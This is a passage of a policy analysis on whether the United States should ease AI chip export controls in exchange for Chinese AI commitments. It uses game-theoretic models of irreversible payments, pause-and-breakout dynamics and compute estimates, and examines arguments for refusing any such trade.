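# Trading Chip Access for Chinese AI Commitments When Chips Cannot Be Taken Back

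## What each side would give in a trade of chips for AI commitments

The United States restricts the sale to China of advanced AI chips, which train and run large AI models, and of the machines needed to make the chips. Some people propose easing these restrictions in exchange for Chinese commitments on AI, which could range from regular talks to a verified limit on training. China could withdraw its commitments at any time, but the United States could not take back chips and know-how that had already reached China. This irreversibility asymmetry is the main difficulty with any such trade, and it affects both whether to trade and how.

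### Chips, memory and tools

An AI chip performs a few kinds of arithmetic many trillions of times a second. The American company Nvidia is the dominant designer, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures its chips. A fast processor is of little use unless data reaches it in time, so manufacturers mount stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. American rules score each chip on "total processing performance", which combines the number of operations per second with the precision of each operation, and measure memory by how many gigabytes it can move per second.

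Chipmaking tools are the machines inside a chip factory. Lithography systems, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, are among the most important. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced lithography systems, and Tokyo Electron of Japan makes machines for other steps in chipmaking.

Compute, the computing capacity available for AI work, matters at two stages. Training a model means adjusting its parameters over a huge body of data, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model, known as inference, takes far less computing per question, but using AI throughout an economy means answering a great many questions. Rhodium Group's mid-2025 research note *Back to the Future* illustrates the difference with the H20, which Nvidia designed for China in 2023 to comply with the American limits. Nvidia cut the chip's raw processing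 power, making it a poor choice for training large models, but gave it strong memory, which suits inference. Rhodium's analysts doubted that this made the chip harmless, because China's plans for AI in manufacturing and logistics require a lot of inference capacity.

The American government justifies its chip controls by what models trained or run with large amounts of compute can be used for. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation among those uses. Compute is not the only input to these models. When some observers concluded from the release of Chinese developer DeepSeek's R1 model that chip limits had failed, Rhodium Group pointed out that DeepSeek had trained it on Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could no longer legally buy.

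### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce, runs the export control system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It keeps a list of controlled goods and requires a licence to send them to restricted destinations. It may review licence applications under a "presumption of denial", which means it refuses them by default, or under "case-by-case review", which means it weighs each one on its merits. An administration can therefore ease the controls considerably by changing the standard of review, without removing any item from the list.

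The present controls date from 7 October 2022. They restricted chipmaking tools and, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, cut China off from chips such as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 design. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the chip controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and the tool controls in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). It described the aim as limiting China's ability to buy or make advanced chips. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, gives the purpose of that round as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry.

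Under these rules, an exporter needs a licence to supply AI chips to a firm with its headquarters in China even if the chips are going to a third country, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance in May. American law also covers many goods that foreign factories make with American technology, under the foreign direct product rules. The bureau has suspended a rule that would extend the controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies until 10 January 2027, under its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

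Washington still depends on three other governments. Taiwan's is one of them because TSMC is based there. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, used two little-known Chinese firms as proxies to obtain processors from TSMC, according to Rhodium Group. In January 2025 the bureau added checks for contract chip factories and packaging companies in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). These factories must now presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled data-centre chip. In November 2026 the bureau narrowed the ways to rebut that presumption.

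The Netherlands and Japan matter because of their toolmakers. In 2025 ASML and Tokyo Electron were still servicing machines that SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, relied on to make advanced chips. According to Faisal's *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (2026), the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would press allied governments to copy American restrictions on tools for China or face American controls on their own tools. It would also end the servicing of machines already installed in China. Up to $9 billion in ASML sales is at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch government has called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*.

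The MATCH Act is one of three export-control bills that congressional leaders want to attach to the annual defence bill. Beijing objected to the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The second bill, the Chip Security Act, would make chipmakers verify that each chip stays at its authorised destination. The third, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of chips in Nvidia's Blackwell class, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. Senator Tim Scott endorsed the bills on 3 December 2026 (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*), giving the last approval they needed to join the package (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). As of early December, they were not yet law.

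### Three American approaches

The idea of bargaining with chips developed largely in a debate about countries other than China. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, uses dozens of interviews to sort American opinion on AI exports into three strategies. The exports in question were mostly to "swing states" such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

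Supporters of a strategy of control want to keep advanced chips, very large data centres and the parameters of the best models among a small group of allies. They tend to expect dramatic breakthroughs soon, so they think even a short lead justifies large sacrifices. Some also argue that adding countries to the race makes it less safe, because each has less time for testing.

Supporters of diffusion want to sell chips widely. Many expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, so that a country gains more from using it broadly than from having it first. They think restrictions make American companies lose markets and give foreign customers a reason to build or buy alternatives. They cite Britain's attempts to block exports of textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which they say mainly shrank the market for British firms.

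Under a strategy of leverage, the United States would trade chip access for concessions, country by country. Lennart Heim of RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI would use this leverage narrowly, to spread safety and security standards for the most powerful systems. Others would ask for a break with Huawei, votes at the United Nations or military basing rights. Winter-Levy sees two practical problems. A government that misjudges its bargaining position will either give away a strategic technology for minor concessions or ask for too much and lose the deal, and perhaps the customer. Negotiation also takes time, and even advocates of leverage expect American bargaining power to shrink as Chinese chip production grows.

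Applying this strategy to China goes well beyond the original debate. By mid-2025, however, Rhodium Group already distinguished between two kinds of American controls on China. "Foundational" controls, chiefly those on chipmaking tools, were meant to hold back Chinese chip production, while "transactional" ones were imposed or lifted by Washington as bargaining required. Trump administration officials placed the H20 ban in the second group, though only after they had decided to reverse it. Buying American chips may draw a swing state closer to the United States, but China is the rival the controls exist to restrain, so any chips it receives in exchange for a promise also add to the capacity that the promise is supposed to limit.

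### What the United States could relax

The smallest concession would be to allow more sales of the older chips. Since January 2026 the bureau has used case-by-case review for applications to export the H200 and chips of equal or lower performance. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits the performance score to 21,000 and memory bandwidth to 6,500 gigabytes per second. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the volume shipped to American customers, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the exporter must show that the sales will not delay American orders. The buyer must screen its own customers. None of these conditions requires a commitment on AI from the Chinese government, so the United States could add one, or offer looser terms in return for one.

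Current chips (Blackwell and its equivalents) would be worth more, but they still face a presumption of denial. If Congress passes the AI Overwatch Act, an administration could not offer them for at least 18 months unless the final text allows for exceptions. The line between older and current chips is also disputed. The Biden administration held the permitted level roughly fixed, which Rhodium Group calls "freeze-in-place", so that China would fall further behind as American chips improved. A "sliding scale" would raise the level as Chinese chips improve, to keep Chinese buyers on American products. Washington would then relax some limits even without a trade, leaving it less to offer in exchange for commitments.

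High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes next because it would help China build its own AI chips. A Chinese designer that can get processors made cannot finish its product without enough HBM to mount beside them, and Chinese firms stockpiled HBM while American rules still allowed it. Chipmaking tools would help even more, since a factory can use one to make chips for years. Servicing belongs with tools because an installed machine gradually becomes less useful without repairs, software updates and training. Relaxing controls on tools from ASML or Tokyo Electron would require Dutch or Japanese consent, respectively.

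Rented compute is a different concession, because the chips stay in a data centre outside China and the Chinese customer uses them over a network. This was legal for years, because the bureau said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export (Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). The rule of 19 November 2026 largely ended this access. It requires a licence to supply AI chips to any data centre in the world that will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with computing power above a combined score of 12 million (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). That is about 570 chips at the January ceiling, a small cluster for frontier training. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.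 The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. It also adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion.

The bureau will review data-centre applications case by case, so Washington could relax this control by approving more of them. This could be the largest concession, because with enough approvals a Chinese developer could train on the newest chips in quantities that no shipment of older chips would match.

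### What China could promise

Some of the possible commitments come from the leverage debate. Winter-Levy lists incident reporting, national AI safety institutes that work with foreign counterparts, and chip registries among the conditions Washington might set for third countries. Limits on releasing models and on training go well beyond that list. The table runs from the smallest concession for China to the largest. This ordering is a judgement, and Beijing might rank the middle rows differently.

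| Commitment | What China would do | Main cost to China | How others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | Send officials to regular meetings on AI risk | Very little | Attendance is plain to see |
| Incident reporting | Tell other governments when an AI system causes serious harm or nearly does | Embarrassment, and some exposure of weaknesses | Only where the effects show outside the company or country |
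| Shared safety testing | Let Chinese and foreign experts run agreed tests on the same models | Disclosure of what its models can do | Testers see the results, but only for models they receive |
| Limits on releasing dangerous models | Stop developers from publishing or selling models that fail agreed tests | Lost users and influence abroad | Public releases are visible; secret use is not |
| Chip declarations | State how many AI chips it has and where they are | Disclosure of strategic capacity | Sales records and site inspections |
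| Verified cap or pause on training | Keep training below an agreed amount of compute, or stop it | The chance to match or overtake the United States | Continuous monitoring of large data centres |

A promise to hold talks is the easiest to obtain and the least likely to change anything by itself. The two governments already meet at the highest level. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026 while Senate Democrats pressed Trump over export controls. Incident reports and shared tests would give outsiders real information, though China would choose much of what they saw.

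A limit on releases would be the first promise to restrain what Chinese companies do. It could matter a lot for models whose parameters anyone can download, because a developer cannot recall the copies. But it would leave the Chinese government free to train the same model and use it privately.

Chip declarations restrain nothing directly, but they help one party verify that another is keeping its commitments. Inspectors who do not know where the chips are cannot tell whether China is obeying a training cap. The declarations would also have to cover smuggled chips and chips made in Chinese factories, neither of which appear in American sales records. A training cap or pause is the commitment that might conceivably persuade an American government to give up controls on tools, but China could end it by starting a larger training run.

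## Why chips cannot be taken back and promises can

The argument against paying for AI commitments with chips has five premises:

1. American control over a chip ends on delivery.
2. The chip stays useful for years, with or without American help.
3. China can stop keeping an AI commitment whenever it likes, and no court can make it resume.
4. Chips that China already owns give it no reason to keep the commitment. Only what it still stands to gain or lose can do that.
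5. More chips make China stronger, so breaking the commitment may be more attractive after the payment than before it.

If these claims hold, the United States should not hand over a large stock of chips up front in return for a promise. This leaves open whether handing them over gradually would work.

Export controls do not give the United States control over a chip after it is sold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls assume officials can check who uses a chip after the sale and detect diversion through other countries, but give them no way to do either. The Chip Security Act would help officials locate chips, but not recover them.

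Some existing proposals would face this problem. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could buy large amounts of compute if they signed a verifiable commitment to safe and secure chip practices and passed a compliance check. If a country later broke its commitment, cutting it off would stop new purchases but leave it with the chips it had already bought. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar weakness in shared export controls, which seem hard to protect against a member that later decides to break the agreement.

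### Why two states can want a deal and still not get one

The theory behind the argument comes from the study of war. War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some settlement that would leave both better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave two reasons why rational states sometimes fail to reach one. The first is that each side conceals its strength or resolve to get better terms. The second is a commitment problem. No authority stands above states to enforce their agreements, so a state that will later have a reason to break a settlement cannot convince the other side that it will comply. This can happen even when the two sides fully understand each other's motives.

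Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight face to face. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Repeated dealings usually help people cooperate because a cheat can expect retaliation, but they don't help here because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

Whether repeating the chip trade would help depends on how much damage one breach could do. If China could break a training cap and gain a decisive lead before anyone noticed, stopping chip sales would come too late to matter. If a breach would do only limited damage, the United States could respond by withholding the next delivery, and one can calculate how much that delivery would have to be worth to deter a breach.

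### The price of a promise

Suppose the United States delivers chips once a year, each delivery is worth f to China, and China gives up c a year by keeping its promise, for example because of the models it does not train. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much China cares about the future. At δ = 0.9, a benefit of 1 next year is worth 0.9 today. The United States discovers a breach only after that year's chips have arrived, and then stops deliveries for good.

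If China always keeps the promise, it gains f − c every year, which adds up to (f − c)/(1 − δ) in today's value. If it breaks the promise, it saves the cost and still receives this year's chips, but gets nothing afterwards, so it gains f. Compliance pays if

(f − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ f, which simplifies to f ≥ c/δ.

Next year's delivery must have a value f that, discounted to today by δ, is at least the cost c of keeping the promise this year. If c = 1 and δ = 0.9, f must be at least 1.11.

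A stream of chip deliveries worth 1.11 a year can induce China to keep its promise, and has a present value of 11.1. If the United States instead delivered chips worth 11.1 all at once, China would have them whether or not it kept the promise. Keeping it forever would reduce China's payoff by 10 in present value, so China would do better to break it immediately. A single delivery worth 20 or 100 would fail for the same reason.

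Slow detection raises the minimum value each delivery must have. If five deliveries arrived before the United States discovered a breach, the condition would become f ≥ c/δ⁵, and each delivery would have to be worth at least 1.69. Doubts about American reliability also raise the minimum. If there were a 10 percent chance each year that Congress or a new president would end the sales regardless of what China did, the effective discount factor would fall to 0.81 and the minimum would rise to 1.23.

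A more patient China would keep the promise in return for smaller deliveries. With a discount factor of 0.99, they would need to be worth only 1.01. But patience can also make terms harder to agree on. In a 1998 paper, *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation*, Fearon treats cooperation as two linked problems, agreeing on terms and then enforcing them. States that care a lot about the future find an agreement easier to enforce, but they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, because they will live with those terms for longer.

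Deliveries may also lose value over time. Suppose the first is worth 2 and each later one is worth 10 percent less than the one before, perhaps because Chinese chips are improving. The seventh delivery is then worth 1.06. In the sixth year, with a year still to wait, China would value it at only 0.96. That is less than the 1 it gives up by keeping the promise, so it would break the promise that year. An American government that foresaw this would not make the sixth delivery. With no sixth delivery to wait for, China would break the promise in the fifth year, so the United States would not make the fifth delivery either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the deal never starts.

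A known end date undermines the deal in the same way. If both governments know that the tenth delivery is the last, China has no reason to keep its promise in year ten, and the United States has no reason to deliver that year. Year nine then becomes the last year, and the same reasoning applies to it and to each year before it. Real governments rarely know such dates exactly or reason back through so many steps, so a deal might survive for a while. Still, a fixed-term trade with nothing valuable at the end is badly designed. An open-ended trade is safer, provided that the chance of it ending in any given year is small.

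### Why irreversible payments have to be gradual

Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, studied a more general version of this problem. In every round, two players each choose a level of cooperation, which they can never lower later. Cooperating more makes a player worse off and the other better off. In an ordinary repeated game, a player can punish a cheat by cooperating less, which Lockwood and Thomas call a "stick". When cooperation is irreversible, players have only "carrots", the further increases in cooperation that they can withhold.

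Players therefore cannot move to full cooperation at once, because no future reward would remain to enforce it. On the best sustainable path, cooperation rises in every round but never reaches its limit. In one example, each player's payoff is the other's level of cooperation minus half the square of its own, and full cooperation is a level of 1. With a discount factor of 0.8, the players start at 0.4 and climb towards 0.8. The limit equals the discount factor, so more patient players get closer to full cooperation but never reach it.

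The shortfall arises because, near full cooperation, a further step by both players brings each almost no net gain, while a player who skips the step still avoids the whole loss from taking it. Lockwood and Thomas also examined payoffs that rise in a straight line up to full cooperation. In that case, players who are patient enough can approach full cooperation in ever smaller steps, but players below a critical level of patience cannot cooperate at all, so breaking a concession into instalments does not guarantee that a deal is possible.

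In the model, neither player can reverse a step. It applies, for example, to disarmament in which each side destroys weapons that would be hard to rebuild. In a chip trade, the American deliveries are irreversible but most of the Chinese commitments are not. This makes the trade harder to sustain than the model implies, because China could abandon its whole commitment and keep the chips, while a player who cheats in the model can only refuse to take the next step.

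In an earlier version of the paper, players could reverse a small percentage of their cooperation. This made cheating more profitable but also made punishment harsher, and Lockwood and Thomas found that the harsher punishment mattered more when reversibility was small. Even a limited American ability to withdraw something already given could therefore support a better deal. The United States could withdraw access to rented compute, but it generally could not take back chips in a Chinese data centre.

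### Payments that change the balance of power

In the example above, the only effect of a delivery is to give China a benefit. Real chips would also make China stronger, much as strategic territory does. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled two states that repeatedly divide territory, where each state's current share determines its chances in a future war.

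Fearon found that the states never fight if small transfers change the odds of winning only slightly, even though each concession makes the next demand harder to resist. In each round, the demanding state takes just enough to leave its rival indifferent between conceding and fighting. Suppose the odds of winning equal the share of territory, the discount factor is 0.9, and a war would harm the conceding state as much as losing one round's yield from all the disputed territory. The demanding state then takes 1 percent of the territory each round, and a rival that started with half would lose everything in about 50 rounds.

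The process does not always end this way. The side that starts behind loses everything or nearly everything if a little extra territory improves a state's odds a lot, but the concessions lead to a stable division if the odds respond less sharply. For the chip trade, the equivalent question is how sharply extra compute improves China's position. Gradual sales make a sudden breakdown less likely, but a long series of sales, each too small to be worth refusing, could still add up to a large shift.

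Large jumps in power are more dangerous. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that a single mechanism lies behind several kinds of bargaining failure. Suppose state 1 is about to grow stronger. To stop state 2 from attacking first, it must promise state 2 a large enough share of future benefits. But once state 1 is strong, it will not accept less than it could then win by force, and state 2 knows this. Bargaining fails when

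δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

Here M₁ and M₂ are what each state could secure by fighting at a given time, and B is the total value of everything the states are dividing. The left side is the growth in state 1's power over one period. The right side is the surplus, which is what the two states would together save by not fighting.

When states are very patient and war would destroy a share d of the benefits, bargaining fails if state 1's chance of winning will rise by more than d/(1 − d). If war would destroy 20 percent, the threshold is 25 percentage points. Fearon's 1996 model had implied that almost any sudden jump in a state's chance of winning, such as from taking a mountain pass, could cause war between patient states. Powell traced this result to how the model counted the losses from war, which made them very small for patient states. If war instead destroys a fixed share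 of the benefits, the jump has to pass the same threshold, which is 25 points in this example.

Without a chip deal, the result is more likely to be continued export controls and an unrestrained race than war. The surplus from a deal is whatever the two countries would save by avoiding that race. The comparison still helps to rank the concessions. Unlike a state that watches a rival's economy grow, the United States would choose the size of each shift in power. A few thousand H200s at a time would probably change little. Advanced chipmaking tools, or unrestricted access to rented Blackwell-class compute, could change China's position much more in one step, so they would be much riskier to trade for a promise.

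### How chips could shorten the pause they pay for

If the promise is a pause in training, more compute for China could make the pause harder to maintain. Economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. Its capability scale runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

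The follower advances through its own research, which speeds up as it gains compute and better models, and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6 percent of the capability gap each month. It supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start, but its contribution shrinks as the gap narrows because there is less left to copy. The catch-up time, which is how long the follower needs to draw level if the leader stops, is therefore 12 months, twice the follower's six-month lag.

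In an agreed pause, both countries stop research that makes models more capable but continue safety research. Either could attempt a breakout by secretly resuming the forbidden research. If the leader discovers the follower's breakout before the follower catches up, it can restart its own research. But both countries' compute doubles every six months during the pause, so a follower that breaks out later catches up faster. Catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years, even though neither country's models have improved.

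Monitoring has to make a breakout too risky to be worth attempting. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 from a successful pause, 3.2 from a breakout that the other side does not answer, and 1.0 from an open race. A breakout discovered in time also leads to a race, so a 32 percent chance of timely discovery makes a breakout worth no more than the pause. The monitoring needed to achieve that chance within 12 months lowers each country's payoff by 0.86, which is less than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. As catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have less time to discover a breakout and must look harder to achieve the same chance, which lowers the payoff further. At month 18.9, catch-up time drops below 6.9 months, and the monitoring takes away more than the country gains by avoiding a race.

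Gan then repeats the exercise with followers whose research is closer to the leader's. In the table, a pause is "supportable" as long as both countries would be willing to pay for enough monitoring to deter a breakout.

| Follower's own research (leader = 1) | Share of its initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start | Last month in which a pause is supportable |
|---|---|---|---|
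| 0.13 (baseline) | 81% | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 0.27 | 61% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 0.42 | 41% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| 0.71 | 0% | 6.0 months | Never |
| 1.00 (equal compute) | 0% | 4.4 months | Never |

Roughly doubling the follower's own research, from 0.13 to 0.27, shortens the pause by more than half. If the follower has equal compute, deterrence requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the baseline, and no pause can start at the baseline monitoring cost. At half that cost, even a follower with equal compute could join a pause, because a catch-up time of 3.45 months would be enough. Better monitoring could offset some of the damage from extra chips.

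Gan does not model a sale of chips, and the table does not isolate the effect of one, because each row lowers diffusion as well as raising the follower's own research. In all but the last row, these two changes leave the follower's initial speed the same. A real delivery of chips would raise China's own research without stopping the flow of ideas from American labs, so China would catch up faster than the table indicates for the same level of research. But moving from one row to the next takes much more compute. In the model, doubling the pace of research takes four times the compute, so going from 0.13 to 0.27 means roughly quadrupling the compute behind the follower's research.

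The baseline also gives some reason to worry less about chips. Because the follower gets most of its progress from diffusion, cutting its own research speed by a quarter adds only 1.5 months to catch-up time, while halving diffusion adds 2.9 months. If the two countries resemble Gan's baseline, protecting American research methods would delay catch-up more than moderately tightening hardware controls.

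Gan describes the inputs as illustrative, so none of these dates is a forecast. No evidence guides the values that the two governments are assumed to place on survival and control. The follower's lag and catch-up time are also judgements, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The result also depends on the definition of success, because the game counts a breakout as decisive once the follower overtakes the paused leader. If all that mattered was reaching the top of the capability scale first, the breakout would not be decisive in the baseline, because the leader would still get there first even if it waited until the scheduled end of a 36-month pause. It is more believable that a follower with more compute leaves the leader less time to respond than that the dates are right.

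### What could weaken the argument

The case against delivering chips up front assumes that hardware keeps its value. If chips wore out or became obsolete within a year, China would need a new delivery every year, so the United States could not provide everything up front. Chips last longer than that, but the faster they lose value, the less a past delivery weakens American leverage. The argument is stronger for chipmaking tools, which stay productive longer than chips, and for know-how, which does not wear out.

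It also assumes that future access is worth little to China. That value is the advantage of American technology over whatever China could otherwise use. As Chinese chips improve, f falls, and it could drop below the level that keeps the promise worthwhile. But deliveries can create a need for more deliveries. Chisik (1998) examined trade agreements in which countries specialise and make investments useful only with a particular partner. These sunk costs increase the penalty for breaking the agreement later, so cooperation starts slowly and then deepens. Chinese companies that built their software and data centres around Nvidia's chips would similarly lose more from a later cut-off. This would help only if Beijing allowed the dependence to grow, which it has obvious reasons not to do.

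The result depends most on the assumption that breaking a promise carries no penalty beyond the loss of future chips. If it also carries a one-time penalty, b, China complies when f ≥ [c − (1 − δ)b]/δ. With the earlier numbers, a penalty of 5 lowers the minimum value of each delivery from 1.11 to 0.56. A penalty of 10, which equals the whole future cost of keeping the promise, lowers it to zero, so China would keep its promise even if the United States had delivered all the chips on the first day.

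A penalty of that size may be hard to create. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers the reverse case, in which the United States promises not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. One option it discusses is "tying hands", which means taking steps now that attach a penalty to breaking the promise later, such as making a public pledge that puts the government's reputation at stake. It identifies two obstacles. A penalty that seems large today may look small to a country that has since become much more powerful, and a country's leaders or their aims may change after the promise. Both obstacles apply equally to a Chinese promise. The first is especially troublesome in a chip trade, because the chips add to China's power.

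China also could not recover the months it lost to a training pause, even though it could resume training the day after leaving it. The United States could accept a year of Chinese restraint and then refuse the next chip delivery, so China would also have reason not to go first. The difference in reversibility is therefore greatest for promises that are easy to keep, such as talks and incident reports, and smaller for a long pause, in which China would lose time as well as freedom of action.

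## The case for refusing to trade export controls

Some of the strongest supporters of the controls would keep them out of any bargain with China, however well designed. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told The Wire China (2025) that strong controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools "should not be up for negotiation". He thinks frontier AI will bring military and intelligence advantages that the United States should never surrender to a competitor. By then the controls had become part of trade talks. Biden's officials had presented them as a national security measure, while President Trump seemed to treat them as tools for economic dealmaking (Fortune, 2025).

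Others support nearly the same policy without considering an AI deal. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026), David Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute think tank, urged Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, calls for tighter controls and supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but does not propose easing the controls to get commitments. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In the same essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking tools, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s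 AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

Supporters of this position tend to treat three independent claims as one: that compute is the decisive American advantage, that a lead gives the United States time to be careful, and that the controls build leverage for a better deal later. These claims would imply different responses to a serious Chinese offer.

### Compute as the decisive advantage

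Feith lists talent, capital, energy, data and compute as the inputs that will decide the competition. China has excellent engineers and plenty of electricity, but far less compute. Compute is also the input that American policy can most easily keep from China. Tarun Chhabra (2025) of Anthropic similarly told the Senate that access to chips and tools is the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

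According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the compute used in a frontier training run has grown by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018. At that rate, a country that started with enough compute for a frontier run and added none would, two years later, have about one eighteenth of what it needed. China therefore needs a great many good chips. Feith reports that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

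Anthropic expects this advantage to compound. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which take compute, so the country with more chips should also discover more ways to use them well. As AI models do more of the research themselves, extra chips will speed up that research further.

Feith argues that Beijing would pursue self-reliance in chips whatever Washington did, because China built up its solar, battery and high-speed rail industries without facing comparable controls. This is a reply to the common objection that China will make its own chips if it cannot buy American ones. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* adds that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand. American chips would therefore add to China's compute instead of replacing Huawei's. If that is right, Washington cannot treat a sale as a minor concession on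 the grounds that China would have had the compute anyway.

The main evidence against the compute argument is that Chinese models have stayed close to American ones. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months", which is small for such a large difference in hardware. Anthropic attributes the small lead to smuggled chips, chips rented in other countries, and distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. That explanation is consistent with compute being essential, but it also means hardware controls have not been enough to secure a long lead. In Gan's model, too, a follower gets most of its early progress from the leader's ideas.

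Even if compute is decisive, the United States could still gain by trading it for something more valuable. A verified cap on Chinese training, for example, would restrict the use of compute that most worries Feith. The compute argument rules out every trade only if China could not credibly promise such a cap, so a good enough answer to this commitment problem would weaken the argument.

The argument is strongest for chipmaking tools, which Feith says may be the most important export-control issue. A Chinese commitment would have to be very durable to justify a concession on these tools.

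### How much compute sales would transfer

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has estimated how chip sales to China would affect the American advantage by comparing how much AI computing power each country would obtain in 2026 under different policies. Its starkest figures concern the B30A, a version of Blackwell that Nvidia designed for China and that Trump withheld in trade negotiations in 2025.

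| Policy in 2026 | Estimated result |
|---|---|
| No American exports to China and no smuggling | United States obtains 31 times as much as China |
| B30A sales allowed | American advantage falls below 4 times |
| Most aggressive exports of the B30A and comparable chips from other American companies | China obtains 1.1 times as much as the United States |

These figures depend on how many chips China could buy. The B30A is weaker than Nvidia's flagship B300, but buyers can make up for this by buying more. The institute estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20 percent more than a B300 cluster of equal performance and memory bandwidth, a difference that Chinese subsidies could easily cover. A limit on the quality of each chip therefore achieves little without a limit on quantity. The case in which China comes out ahead is extreme, because if the two countries' combined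 supply were fixed, China would have to buy about half of the chips that would otherwise go to American users.

The H200 is an older and weaker chip, but its performance score is still almost ten times the export threshold in force when the Institute for Progress assessed it. In *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), the institute estimated that the January 2026 rule could permit exports of up to one million chips of this class.

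Feith cites the institute's estimate that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026, or 43 to 111 times Huawei's 62,000 to 160,000. (This ratio differs from the 31 in the table because it compares production, not what each country obtains.) If 2.5 H200s do the work of one B300, which is about right for calculations at 8-bit precision, a million H200s would equal 400,000 B300s. American production would then be only roughly 12 to 15 times the sum of Huawei's output and the imports. Unrestricted sales could narrow the gap further. The H200s would count for less if developers made heavy use of Blackwell's ability to calculate at still lower precision, but the institute had seen no evidence of anyone doing so at scale.

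None of these scenarios matched events in 2026. Washington allowed H200 sales under restrictive licences, but Feith reported that no H200s had reached China by April. He thought Chinese reluctance might explain this as much as American discipline. The B30A stayed off the market. Legal sales in those months were therefore close to the no-exports scenario. But that scenario also assumes no smuggling, and smuggled chips may have supplied about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025. A press report cited by Anthropic also said that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models in Southeast Asian data centres.

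The real American advantage was therefore probably well below 31 times. Anthropic cites another study that puts it at about 11 times even if Washington tightens its restrictions. Estimates this far apart are a poor basis for deciding exactly what to demand in return for a chip sale, but both indicate that the United States has much more compute and that large sales would erode its advantage.

### A lead as time to be careful

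Second, Anthropic argues that a close race between Chinese and American developers would make AI less safe, because companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A larger lead would let American developers slow down and still stay ahead. Anthropic thinks that tighter controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it calls "breathing room" for democracies to set the rules.

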